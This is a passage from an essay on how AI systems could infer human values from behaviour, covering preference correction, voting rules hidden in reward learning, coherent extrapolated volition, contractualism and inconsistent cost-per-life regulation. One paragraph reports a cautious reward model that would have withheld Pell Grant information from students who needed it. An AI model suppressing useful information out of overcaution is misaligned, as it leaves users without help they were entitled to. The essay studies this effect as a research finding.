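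Pruning also can't reverse a ranking on which all the choices agree. If the homeowner always turns down some third policy when basic cover is available, discarding a few of his choices can't rank the third policy above basic cover. This usefully restrains an AI system, which could otherwise justify almost anything by calling inconvenient choices mistakes. The restraint disappears if the system may discard all of someone's choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this in cases such as severe dementia, where they suggest using the choices of people who are otherwise similar.

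Deciding what to prune requires an assumption about what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, and behaviour alone can't supply that assumption. The quiz helps because it is a different kind of evidence.

### The missing inner agent

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to this whole style of correction in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that economists who strip out people's mistakes picture each person as a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, and assume that removing the errors would reveal the agent's consistent preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see little reason in psychology to believe that such an agent exists.

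A cafeteria customer might pick cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He knows how both taste and how both affect his health. The display changes what he feels like eating, but he makes no error of fact or logic. So there may be nothing to correct, and no fact about which he "really" prefers.

Bernheim had already worked out one possible reply, which is to keep the method without assuming an inner agent. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents his approach with Rangel as needing no unverifiable assumptions about underlying objectives. The approach leaves cake and fruit unranked, which seems right. Pruning also remains defensible if analysts confine it to factual errors, because Sam was wrong about the wasabi whether or not she has complete and consistent preferences.

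Another reply is that the problem may often be small. The same customer presumably turns down mouldy fruit wherever it is on the counter. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion converges on the standard one as a person's inconsistencies shrink, so a few inconsistencies don't spoil the rest of the data.

Both replies seem good to me for a learner that needs only a partial ranking, but they help less if it needs a single number. If people would pay different amounts to avoid a risk under two wordings of the question, and neither wording misleads them, correction leaves a range of values and no reason to prefer the middle of it. Sugden himself thinks policymakers should protect people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, without first working out what that is.

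### Putting different people on one scale

Even if the learner could correct everyone's choices, it would still have to combine them. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) uses the standard model in which people choose between gambles. Those choices determine a person's utilities except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of her choices, but it gives her ten times the influence on an average.

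The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a society that always respects unanimous preferences must maximise some weighted average of individual utilities. His theorem does not determine the weights. Designers therefore need a normalising assumption to put everyone's choices on a common scale before the learner infers values from them.

Suppose a town can build one thing on an empty site. The table gives three residents' utilities for the four options, with each resident's worst option at 0 and best at 10. Ana's 9 for the library means that she is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of the park and a 10% chance of the car park.

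| Option | Ana | Bo | Cy | One vote each | Range-normalised total | Variance-normalised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 10 | 0 | **2** | 20 | 4.67 |
| Library | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 | **21** | 5.03 |
| Clinic | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 20 | **5.19** |
| Car park | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.10 |

If each resident votes for a favourite, the park wins. Range normalisation gives everyone the same distance between their best and worst scores. The scores in the table already meet this condition, and the library has the highest total. Variance normalisation divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, which is 4.53 for Ana, 4.06 for Bo and 3.63 for Cy, so that everyone's scores have the same spread. This shrinks Ana's scores the most because they lie near the two extremes. Cy gains about 25% in influence relative to Ana, and the clinic wins.

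All three methods treat people equally in some sense, but the residents' behaviour doesn't show which sense is right. The table could show the same scores even if Cy would die without the clinic and Ana merely likes to sit on the grass.

Range normalisation also makes the winner depend on which options the town lists. If the town drops the car park, which was nobody's favourite, Bo's remaining scores run only from 9 to 10. Stretching them back to the full range puts his scores for the library and the clinic at 0, and the park now beats the library by 20 to about 12.

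Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey defend using the median to avoid comparing how strongly people feel. When a policy changes prices, an economist can estimate how much money each person could give up afterwards and be no worse off than before. The policy passes if the median amount is at least zero. This needs no common scale of utility, and a few enormous gains can't dominate the result. But neither can enormous losses, so a policy that gives 51 people $1 each and costs 49 people $1,000 each would pass. Differences in income also affect gains measured in money.

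### The voting rule inside pooled comparisons

A designer does not avoid this decision by pooling everyone's comparisons and fitting one reward function to them, as developers commonly do when they train chatbots on human feedback. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the fitted reward ranks options in exactly the order of their Borda counts. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options.

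When the noisy-choice formula fits the data as well as it can, its predicted win rate for each option, averaged over rivals, equals the win rate in the data. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must rank the options in the same order as the observed win rates. This proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every option any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, traces versions of the underlying mathematics back to work that long predates chatbots.

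In the town, each option faces nine comparisons, three for each resident. If a tie counts as half a win, the park wins 6, the clinic 5.5, the library 4.5 and the car park 2. A learner that pooled the comparisons would build the park, in effect deciding by vote even though its designer had never mentioned voting.

Suppose the options also include a second, nearly identical design for the car park, which each resident ranks level with the first. Ana and Bo put both car parks last, and Cy puts both below the clinic but above the park. The clinic now wins 8.5 of its 12 comparisons and the park only 8, so the learner would build the clinic. Halpern and colleagues discuss this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a practical problem for chatbots, since a language model can easily produce many paraphrases of one answer. One remedy gives less weight to options with many close neighbours, but somebody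 has to define "close". A learner that compared laws would presumably have the same trouble with slightly different versions of one regulation.

The Borda count also gives little weight to how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and the other 20% each gain 100. Showing it raises average utility by 19.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the learner does.

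More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. They also find that the fitted reward does rank options by average utility if the unseen influences on people's answers add the same kind of random noise to every option. That condition probably holds for a crowd of people who agree and sometimes make mistakes, but it doesn't hold for rich and poor students who want different things.

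The theory treats both mistakes and disagreements as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input. This is a serious problem for correcting behaviour first. If 60% of pooled comparisons favour a policy, perhaps 60% of people want it, or perhaps everyone wants it but often misreads the question. Each case needs a different correction, and researchers can't tell which applies from a dataset that doesn't record who made each comparison.

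Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a spread of possible scores for each option, so that designers can at least see where hidden context matters. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the model's input explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined, so the method detected the conflict without anyone labelling it. Another version scored each answer near the bottom of its spread. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, it scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. This rule makes the system cautious wherever people's answers conflict, which is sensible for dangerous requests but would also have hidden the Pell Grant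 information.

### Where the work on aggregation stands

Later research has found that how developers process comparisons can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. It also discards the size of each majority.

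Real reward models can't score every answer independently, either, because they have to generalise to answers that nobody has rated. The survey describes a proof that a model with this limitation can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other. The proof uses a simple linear model, and later work extends it to richer ones. The proof shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

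With one comparison per person, a learner can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two options from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, under fairly mild conditions on how those preferences are structured. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. A learner can't ask for a second comparison about past laws and purchases, though, so it would need records that link several choices to the same person.

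Other researchers accept that they can't be certain of finding the best option, and try to limit how much worse their choice could be. They measure a rule's "distortion", which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the rule delivers, in the worst case that fits the data. Here η is people's degree of rationality, as β was in the noisy-choice formula. For large η, the Borda count's distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². If each person supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion much below η/2.

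A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves that limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time, without using a single reward. It also copes better with populations whose majority preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because it can spread its answers across all three.

These guarantees assume that everyone's utility for every option lies between 0 and 1. Without a limit like this, one person's stake could outweigh everybody else's, and comparisons would never show it. The assumption makes the guarantees possible to prove, but it also caps how much the clinic can matter to Cy.

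## The case for idealised preferences or agreed standards

Correcting behavioural data means starting with the choices people made and removing those that rest on mistakes. Some philosophers and AI researchers give behaviour a much smaller role. One school aims at what people would want under better conditions, even if they have never chosen it. Another thinks inference can't settle what AI should aim for, so people should agree on standards for it or set a few outright.

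### What people would want if they knew more

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those shown by the person's behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew every relevant fact, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a fit state of mind to choose. Harsanyi thinks society should count only these idealised preferences.

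Suppose a quarry worker has always taken the dustiest jobs because they pay $2 an hour more, and nobody has told him that the dust causes lung disease. Bernheim and Rangel's pruning could discard all those choices, but that would leave nothing to learn from. Harsanyi would ask what the worker would choose if he knew, and the answer is probably a cleaner job, which he has never taken. Idealisation can therefore reject all of a person's past choices, but only by predicting a choice that nobody has observed.

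Harsanyi made a person's own wants the final test of what is good for them. Earlier utilitarians could call a desire irrational because satisfying it brought no pleasure. Harsanyi rejected any such outside standard, but he still needed to explain how people can want what is bad for them. He argued that such wants conflict with what they would prefer if they were better informed.

The philosopher Peter Railton refined this idea in 1986. Suppose a woman who knows no chemistry wonders whether to read a beginner's textbook. A version of her who knew everything would have no use for the book. Railton therefore asks what the fully informed version would want her ordinary self to want in her actual situation. As an adviser, the informed self would recommend the book. In Railton's own example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk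 would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would know this and would want him to want clear fluids.

More information won't necessarily make a cruel person kind. Harsanyi therefore excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social total, even when they are among someone's true preferences. He reasons that our duties to others rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. Robert Goodin defended a similar filter in his 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences*. He distinguished filtering the preferences that go into a collective decision from filtering its results, as constitutional rights do.

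The difference matters when a harm is too small for any right to forbid it. Suppose 60 villagers dislike the other 40, and each of the 60 would gain one unit of satisfaction if the road to the minority's temple stayed broken. Each of the 40 would gain one unit from a repair. Adding up satisfaction would leave the road broken, by 60 units to 40, and a right to worship wouldn't change this, because a bad road doesn't close the temple. Laundering removes the 60 units of spite, so the village repairs the road. However, somebody has to distinguish spite from an honest opinion that the money would do more good elsewhere, and a vote against the repair looks the same in both cases. Harsanyi conceded that he had no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate when he wrote that such a theory would be a major advance.

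### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2004) extended idealisation to all of humanity, to provide a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls A Fred's decision and B his "volition". The AI would estimate everybody's volition on much harder questions and act where those volitions agree.

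Yudkowsky describes the target as what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Knowing more corrects Fred's guess about the boxes, and thinking faster would let him find easier ways to get what he wants. Being more the person he wishes he were resolves inner conflict. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition. Growing up further together accounts for how people affect one another's values.

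Three measures limit how far the AI may act on such estimates. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the result contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop things more readily than it starts them. If our far-future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow, the AI would have a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying it, but a poor one for filling our lives with it. If the estimates are too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down.

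Yudkowsky called the essay "already obsolete" in the essay itself, because he had mixed up a procedure for finding out what humanity wants with a description of a pleasant world. He meant the procedure only as a starting point, which could replace itself with whatever people turned out to want instead. He hoped that programmers would have to choose only where the process starts, which is relevant to the charge that he was imposing his own values.

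Coherent extrapolated volition also requires much more than a record of behaviour. The AI would work from a model of each person's mind, perhaps from a complete readout of the brain. An AI that had only laws, purchases and clicks would first have to infer those minds, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to that inference.

### What idealisation repairs

Idealisation deals best with false beliefs. If officials adopted a rule because they overestimated a danger, we can ask what they would have decided with accurate figures. But the learner still has to know what the officials believed. If it wrongly concludes that they adopted the rule because they valued life highly, it will assume the same high value when it predicts what they would have decided with accurate figures.

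Idealised preferences can also account for weakness of will. Harsanyi requires a suitable state of mind, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online guide to Yudkowsky's proposal, includes better self-control among the improvements that produce the idealised self. A man who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it presumably has an idealised self who goes to bed. But the definition gets this result by stipulating that the self with more control has authority over the other.

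Unequal political power is harder to correct for. A learner that idealised citizens' preferences could ignore laws won by lobbyists, but not the effect of a long advertising campaign on what citizens want. It would still have to decide how much weight to give each citizen, and better information doesn't settle that. Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open even if everyone is perfectly rational, so a sum of utilities that gives each shareholder a weight of 1,000 and each tenant a weight of 1 satisfies its conditions. Harsanyi gets equal weights by adding an axiom that simply requires equal treatment.

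Equal weights mean little without a common scale of utility. Harsanyi supplies one by assuming that two people would react to the same thing in much the same way, once we allow for differences in taste, education and so on. He accepts that nobody can test this directly, but argues that we rely on the same assumption whenever we believe that other people have feelings. That is a good reply to someone who thinks comparisons of utility between people are meaningless, but a designer still wouldn't know which numbers to use. Even if Ana, Bo and Cy were all perfectly informed and calm, the park, the library and the clinic would each win under a different rule.

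Harsanyi's approach handles differences in income better than willingness to pay does, because it measures the strength of a desire by the risks a person will take. Someone who risked his life to escape a government that barred him from university has shown how much he values an education, however poor he is. Income still affects the evidence, since a poor man may take a dangerous job only because he has no safer one.

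Yudkowsky's original rules let strength of feeling affect the result too. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. This could protect a minority with much at stake, but it could also favour zealots, because people with a settled philosophy and strong emotions would count for more than people who see both sides. Yudkowsky gave no formula, and later in the essay he made these rules optional.

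Idealisation may also preserve preferences that people formed to cope with deprivation. A woman whose family never let her go to school may have learned not to want what she couldn't have. If she were told exactly how schooling affects earnings and health, she might believe it and still not want schooling for herself or her daughters. She would have made no factual error, and she might also wish to be the sort of woman who doesn't want it. Yudkowsky could reply that she would feel differently if she had grown up in better company. That may well be true, but somebody would have to choose the imaginary upbringing, and that choice would largely determine what she is judged to want. An AI that treated every modest wish of a poor person as damage would make the opposite mistake, overruling many people who know their own minds.

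### Whether a fully informed self makes sense

David Sobel in 1994 and Connie Rosati in 1995 published influential objections to the fully informed adviser. To say which life would be best for someone, the adviser must know what the possible lives are like, and a person can learn some of that only by living them. Sobel's example is an Amish life lived in ignorance of what the rest of society offers. That ignorance is part of what the life is like, so an adviser who had already sampled other lives couldn't experience it in the same way.

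Even if the adviser lived each life in turn, with her memory wiped in between, she would have to recover all the memories at the end to compare the lives, and a worldly person's memory of innocence may not capture what it was like. Sobel also worried that an adviser with godlike knowledge might see her ordinary self's future much as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that death would be better.

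Rosati stressed that people's reactions to information depend on their character. Fully appreciating both a nun's life and a gambler's might require traits that no one person can combine. We could stipulate a being who combines them, but it isn't obvious why the original person should accept the judgement of someone so unlike her.

A defender can reply that the theory doesn't require full information. To choose between two jobs, the woman needs the facts that bear on those jobs, not acquaintance with every possible life. Yudkowsky's idea of distance also helps answer Rosati's objection. A short-distance volition is one the person would readily accept once someone explained it, and he thinks humans who help each other should rarely go further.

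These replies work, but they narrow the proposal. If idealisation covers only errors that the person would soon admit, it becomes correction with some prediction added, and it will leave many disputes about values unresolved. If it goes further, the doubts about authority apply again. The designer still has to specify which facts are relevant. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences can't themselves determine what counts as full information.

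### Whether reflection leads to one place

Suppose a woman reads two books. One argues that we owe more to our families than to strangers, and the other that we owe everyone the same. Whichever she reads first persuades her and teaches her how to answer the other. She ends up with the same information in either case, but with opposite values, so there is no single answer to what she would want if she had read both.

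Yudkowsky expected something like this, saying that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs. The problem also affects the procedure itself, because different reasonable definitions of volition might improve themselves into different final versions, though he didn't claim to know whether they would converge. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: human values might not converge, and it would be difficult to build.

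The usual reply is that the AI should act only on what every path of reflection has in common. If the woman opposes torture whichever book she reads first, the AI can safely treat that as her view. On families and strangers, it should keep both options open. Yudkowsky likewise wants the AI to wait where humanity hasn't yet decided. This seems right, and it makes the AI much safer, but the paths may have little in common. Arbital gives the example that nearly all extrapolated humans might agree they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips. They would presumably also reject a rule that valued a life at $100, but well-informed and thoughtful people might still disagree about whether to value it at $5 million or $15 million.

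### Agreement in place of inference

If people still disagree after reflection, they could agree on how to live with their differences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors propose that developers align AI systems with goals, standards and principles that people accept despite their different preferences and values. The proposal draws on contractualism, a family of moral theories on which the right principles are those that people could agree to. The standards get their authority from the fairness of the agreement. On a more demanding version, a standard must benefit everyone and also be justifiable to each person it affects, on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject.

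An AI system that moderates an online forum might ban every post containing a slur if it learned its rules from members' pooled reports and clicks. Edelman and colleagues point out that such a ban also catches minority users who have reclaimed a slur as part of their identity. Those users could reasonably object to a blanket ban, but hardly anyone could reasonably object to a ban on using the word to abuse people. If the system instead looked for rules that few could reasonably object to, it would still use members' behaviour as evidence of how each rule affects them, but not to set its goal.

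People may fail to agree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replies that many uses of AI hardly affect outsiders, so if the people involved can't agree, they lose only the gains they could have made by cooperating. It also argues that adding up preferences is worse, because people must first decide how to weigh and compare them, and they will disagree about that even more sharply unless a small group decides for all of humanity. The quarrel over the park, the library and the clinic suggests that this is right.

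People also cannot negotiate every decision an AI system makes, because there are far too many. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems use less demanding methods to approximate agreement when time and computing power are short, and cites evidence that people do the same. A system might simulate the bargain that the people affected would strike, or work out what would happen if everybody acted in the same way. These methods make agreed standards practical, but a simulated agreement is a prediction about what people would accept. The system must therefore infer hypothetical attitudes again, and needs the same kind of evidence about people's minds as a system that learns idealised preferences.

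Who negotiates, and from what position, also matters. Suppose a company and a village are bargaining over a river that could be worth 100 units a year to them together. Without a deal, the company gets 50 and the village gets 10. A deal adds 40 units, and if they split these equally, the company ends up with 70 and the village with 30. But if the company gets 50 without a deal only because its lobbyists once won it the water rights, the agreement preserves the result of that lobbying. An AI that learned values from such agreements would inherit a political distortion it was supposed to avoid.

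*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* aims for mutual benefit, so it is exposed to this problem, though it lists the test of reasonable rejection as an alternative. Under that test, the village could reject the deal because the starting point was unfair. But somebody must decide which rejections are reasonable, and the villagers and the company will probably disagree about that too. Young children and future generations can't attend the negotiation, so other people must speak for them.

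### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues think that much of the trouble comes from how AI systems represent values. A ranking can record that a woman puts her career above her relationships, but not whether she does so from ambition or because of pressure from others. Written principles can be ambiguous. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to be helpful could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions, because it leaves open how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty. The field does seem to need more precision, since Smart and colleagues found that most of the alignment papers they reviewed never define values.

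Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and how values support one another. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits how people may form sentences without choosing what they say. A model might admit only things that are part of living well, which would exclude acquiring wealth because wealth is a means to something else. It might require that a community accepts a norm, or that a value proves useful from many points of view. It might require a new value to improve on an old one, for example by accounting for something the old one overlooked.

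Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and others developed. Participants considered how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. A language model interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to emphasise giving her chances to consult trusted mentors and ways to connect the decision with her faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined those judgements into a network to find the values that participants considered wisest.

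Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive on such a divisive question. But the result comes from one country, and people can think a process is fair even if it misdescribed their values.

The difficulty is that someone has to choose the concepts the method uses. The method filters out ideological slogans and treats the appeal to the Bible as a surface statement with a deeper value underneath. Some participants probably welcomed that. But a believer might say that obedience to scripture was the value, and that a secular interviewer turned it into advice to consult mentors. If the method's grammar for values can't express this, it affects their content as well as their form. Edelman and colleagues can fairly answer that every method embeds some view of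 what matters, and that an explicit view is easier to challenge. They also acknowledge that the approach is mostly theoretical so far, with few implementations.

Some methods in this research infer norms directly from collective behaviour by looking for conduct that individual desires don't explain. If commuters queue although each would gain by pushing in, the learner infers a norm of queuing. This could recover shared standards that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would mistake for private tastes. But people also act against their desires out of fear or dependence. Citizens who hate paying bribes but pay them because the clinic won't treat them otherwise would show a similar pattern.

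### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, are also dissatisfied with preferences but distrust agreement as a remedy. If the parties to a negotiation accept bribery or caste segregation, they may agree on standards that endorse these practices. Kazeev and Phan instead propose four minimum requirements that no local preference can override.

| Requirement | What a system must do | What people's behaviour rewards instead |
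|---|---|---|
| Competence | Give advice that achieves the user's goal | Agreement, fluency and confidence |
| Accuracy | Match reality, as measured by tests such as forecasting scores | Novel falsehoods, which spread faster online than the truth |
| Honesty | Avoid misleading people about what its own estimates indicate | Flattery |
| Lawfulness | Respect rules that apply predictably to everyone | Favours and bribes, where these are normal |

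Competence is the objective, and the other three limit how a system may pursue it. If only a lie would make a user drop a doomed business plan, the system may choose its emphasis carefully, as a good doctor would, but it may not lie, even for the user's benefit. It may help write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial. Beyond these minimum standards, a system should adapt to local views on questions such as economic growth against conservation, where no outside test shows that one side is correct.

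The argument relies heavily on gaps between what people say they want and what they reward. People say they want an accurate and honest AI, but when they compare answers they tend to favour ones that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan conclude that developers should follow the stated preference. This is persuasive for chatbots, because the developers themselves treat flattery as a defect.

The evidence about whole societies is weaker. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. They also cite a finding that 68% of Europeans think bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. Both results describe what people believe happens around them, which many of them may detest. A better example is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq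 and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan regard such attitudes as rational adaptations to bad institutions, and they worry that an AI that learned them would help keep those institutions in place.

Following what people say doesn't always lead to the floor, either. Kazeev and Phan don't want AI to endorse the view that a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, but they report that about 30% of adults worldwide hold it. They could say that evidence of harm to children makes this partly a question of accuracy, but then their case would rest on that evidence rather than on the gap between what people say and what they do.

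### Whether the floor is a cultural choice

Critics could say that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are a Western, post-Enlightenment selection. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of this floor comes from within some tradition, but reply that its four values differ in structure from those it excludes. A developer can check accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against the system's own estimates, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably, all without asking what a population prefers. Views on gender roles have no such external test. Kazeev and Phan add that nearly any set of goals needs accurate information, competent help, honesty and predictable rules to succeed.

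The reply is convincing for accuracy and competence. As Kazeev and Phan note, Yudkowsky's procedure already presupposes both, because it is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The reply is less convincing for honesty and lawfulness. Being able to measure something doesn't show that it should override other values. An auditor can check whether an office hires relatives, but a man who believes he owes his nephew a job doesn't accept that impartial hiring matters more than family. A corrupt official may also achieve his goals best when the rules are unpredictable. Kazeev and Phan concede that honesty and lawfulness might not follow from what an idealised humanity would want, and they would keep both regardless. That makes the floor a moral commitment, probably a good one, rather than a neutral standard.

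Even a standard of accuracy needs interpretation. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short written answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of answers, while most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter. This gives some support to a minimum standard that includes accuracy. But the respondents meant different things by truth. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Forecasting scores can settle some of these disagreements, since an election forecast turns out right or wrong whatever its source, but they can't settle what an AI should report when experts are divided and no outcome will ever show who was right.

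It therefore matters a great deal who sets and interprets the floor. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version with reasons, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They say this needs no new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. That makes the plan easier to start, but most of the people affected have no vote over those bodies, so they could object to the floor but not decide what it is. Kazeev and Phan also accept that users would abandon an assistant that refused all spin, so they would hold the assistant to a standard somewhat above that of the surrounding society and tighten that standard over time. The strictness of the floor would then depend partly on what customers will tolerate.

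The floor would also leave much of the regulator's original problem unsolved. The floor could require an AI adviser to estimate correctly how many lives a safety rule would save, to disclose its uncertainty and to refuse to hide the costs, but it doesn't determine how much a society should pay to save a life. By Kazeev and Phan's own test, that is a legitimate disagreement about values, and the adviser should present the range of reasonable views.

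## Does inconsistent regulation show that a society has no stable valuation?

Governments look especially inconsistent in how much they pay to save a life. It is hard to see what valuation an AI system could learn from a society that spends $9 million to prevent one death and refuses to spend $1 million to prevent another. The lack of a settled view is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

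### What the cost-per-life studies found

Most of the evidence comes from the United States. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) lists 587 measures that reduce some group's risk of premature death. They include vaccinations, advice to stop smoking, fire prevention, safer cars and aircraft, and controls on toxins such as arsenic and benzene. A measure qualified if someone had published figures on its costs and benefits, even if nobody had adopted it.

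Published analyses count costs differently, so the researchers set common definitions and, where they could, revised the published figures to fit them. They measured each intervention's net cost per year of life saved. For example, if a vaccination programme costs $5 million, avoids $1 million in hospital bills and adds 100 years to people's lives, it costs $40,000 per life-year.

| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year saved |
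|---|---|
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |

The median toxin control cost 58 times as much per life-year as the median injury measure. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per life-year.

John Morrall, an economist at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), had already compiled a similar table for federal rules. In *A Review of the Record*, Morrall (1986) found 44 rules with reasonably complete information. Agencies had issued 26 of them, were still considering 10 and had rejected 8. In 1984 dollars, the cost per life saved ranged from $100,000 for collapsible steering columns to $72 billion for a proposed limit on formaldehyde. OMB published its own table of 50 rules in 1992, with costs from several hundred thousand dollars to billions.

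Tammy Tengs and John Graham then estimated how many lives are lost because of this pattern. They used the 185 measures that had national data, and asked experts how widely each was used. According to *Dying Too Soon* (1997), Tengs's summary for the think tank NCPA, the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. The same money, spent on the most cost-effective measures, would have saved about 1.23 million years. Tengs estimated the difference at around 60,000 lives a year.

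*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) cites the original chapter for the exact figure of 60,200 lives. The chapter also estimated that the country could save as many lives as it already did for $31.1 billion a year less. This saving exceeds the total cost of the measures, which is possible only because some of them save more money than they cost.

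Graham, who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, called the lost lives "statistical murder". Heinzerling, a law professor, objects that many people took this as an accusation against regulation. More than half the potential gain was in medicine, and less than 2% could have come from moving money within the EPA.

### When a spread is a contradiction

When a government adopts a rule, it shows only that it values a life at no less than the rule's cost per life saved. Adopted rules with very different costs can therefore be consistent with each other. The government contradicts itself only if it rejected a rule that would have cost less per life saved than one it adopted.

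By this test, Morrall's table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, is surprisingly consistent. The issued rule with the highest cost per life saved was a ban on the hormone DES in cattle feed, at $132 million. The rejected rule with the lowest was a limit on arsenic from glass manufacturing, at $142 million. Any value per life between those two figures fits all 34 decisions.

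The table also includes some closely comparable rules. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, issued a rule on the chemical acrylonitrile at $37.6 million per life saved and rejected another, presumably stricter one at $308 million. Since the agency, year and chemical were the same, the difference in cost is a natural explanation for the different decisions.

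Still, it would be odd to conclude that Americans valued a life at $137 million. The table covers only rules that reached the official register with enough data to analyse, so it omits cheap measures that nobody proposed. A government that valued a life at $137 million would have looked for those measures. Tengs reports that a fifth of black newborns in the United States were not screened for sickle cell anaemia, although screening cost only $236 per life-year.

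Tengs also found strict contradictions. The EPA had implemented a rule on benzene from waste operations at $19 million per life-year, while OSHA had considered but not implemented a safety standard for electric power work at $59,000 per life-year. The first decision implies that a life-year is worth at least $19 million, and the second that it is worth at most $59,000, over 300 times less. Across 139 proposed regulations, NCPA reports no relationship between cost-effectiveness and implementation. However, the study measured implementation as of 1992, so an unfinished rule could look like a rejected one.

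### Flawed data

Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from the studies themselves. Of the 185 measures in the misallocation study, 90 were environmental, and Heinzerling found that the EPA had implemented only 11 of those. Of the 90, 31 were bans on particular asbestos products, but the EPA never banned ten of the products, and a court overturned the bans on the other 21. The most expensive measure in the 1995 study, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year, had never been proposed.

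The toxin-control median of $2.8 million comes from a list that includes many measures the country declined to pay for, so it is not what the country was paying.

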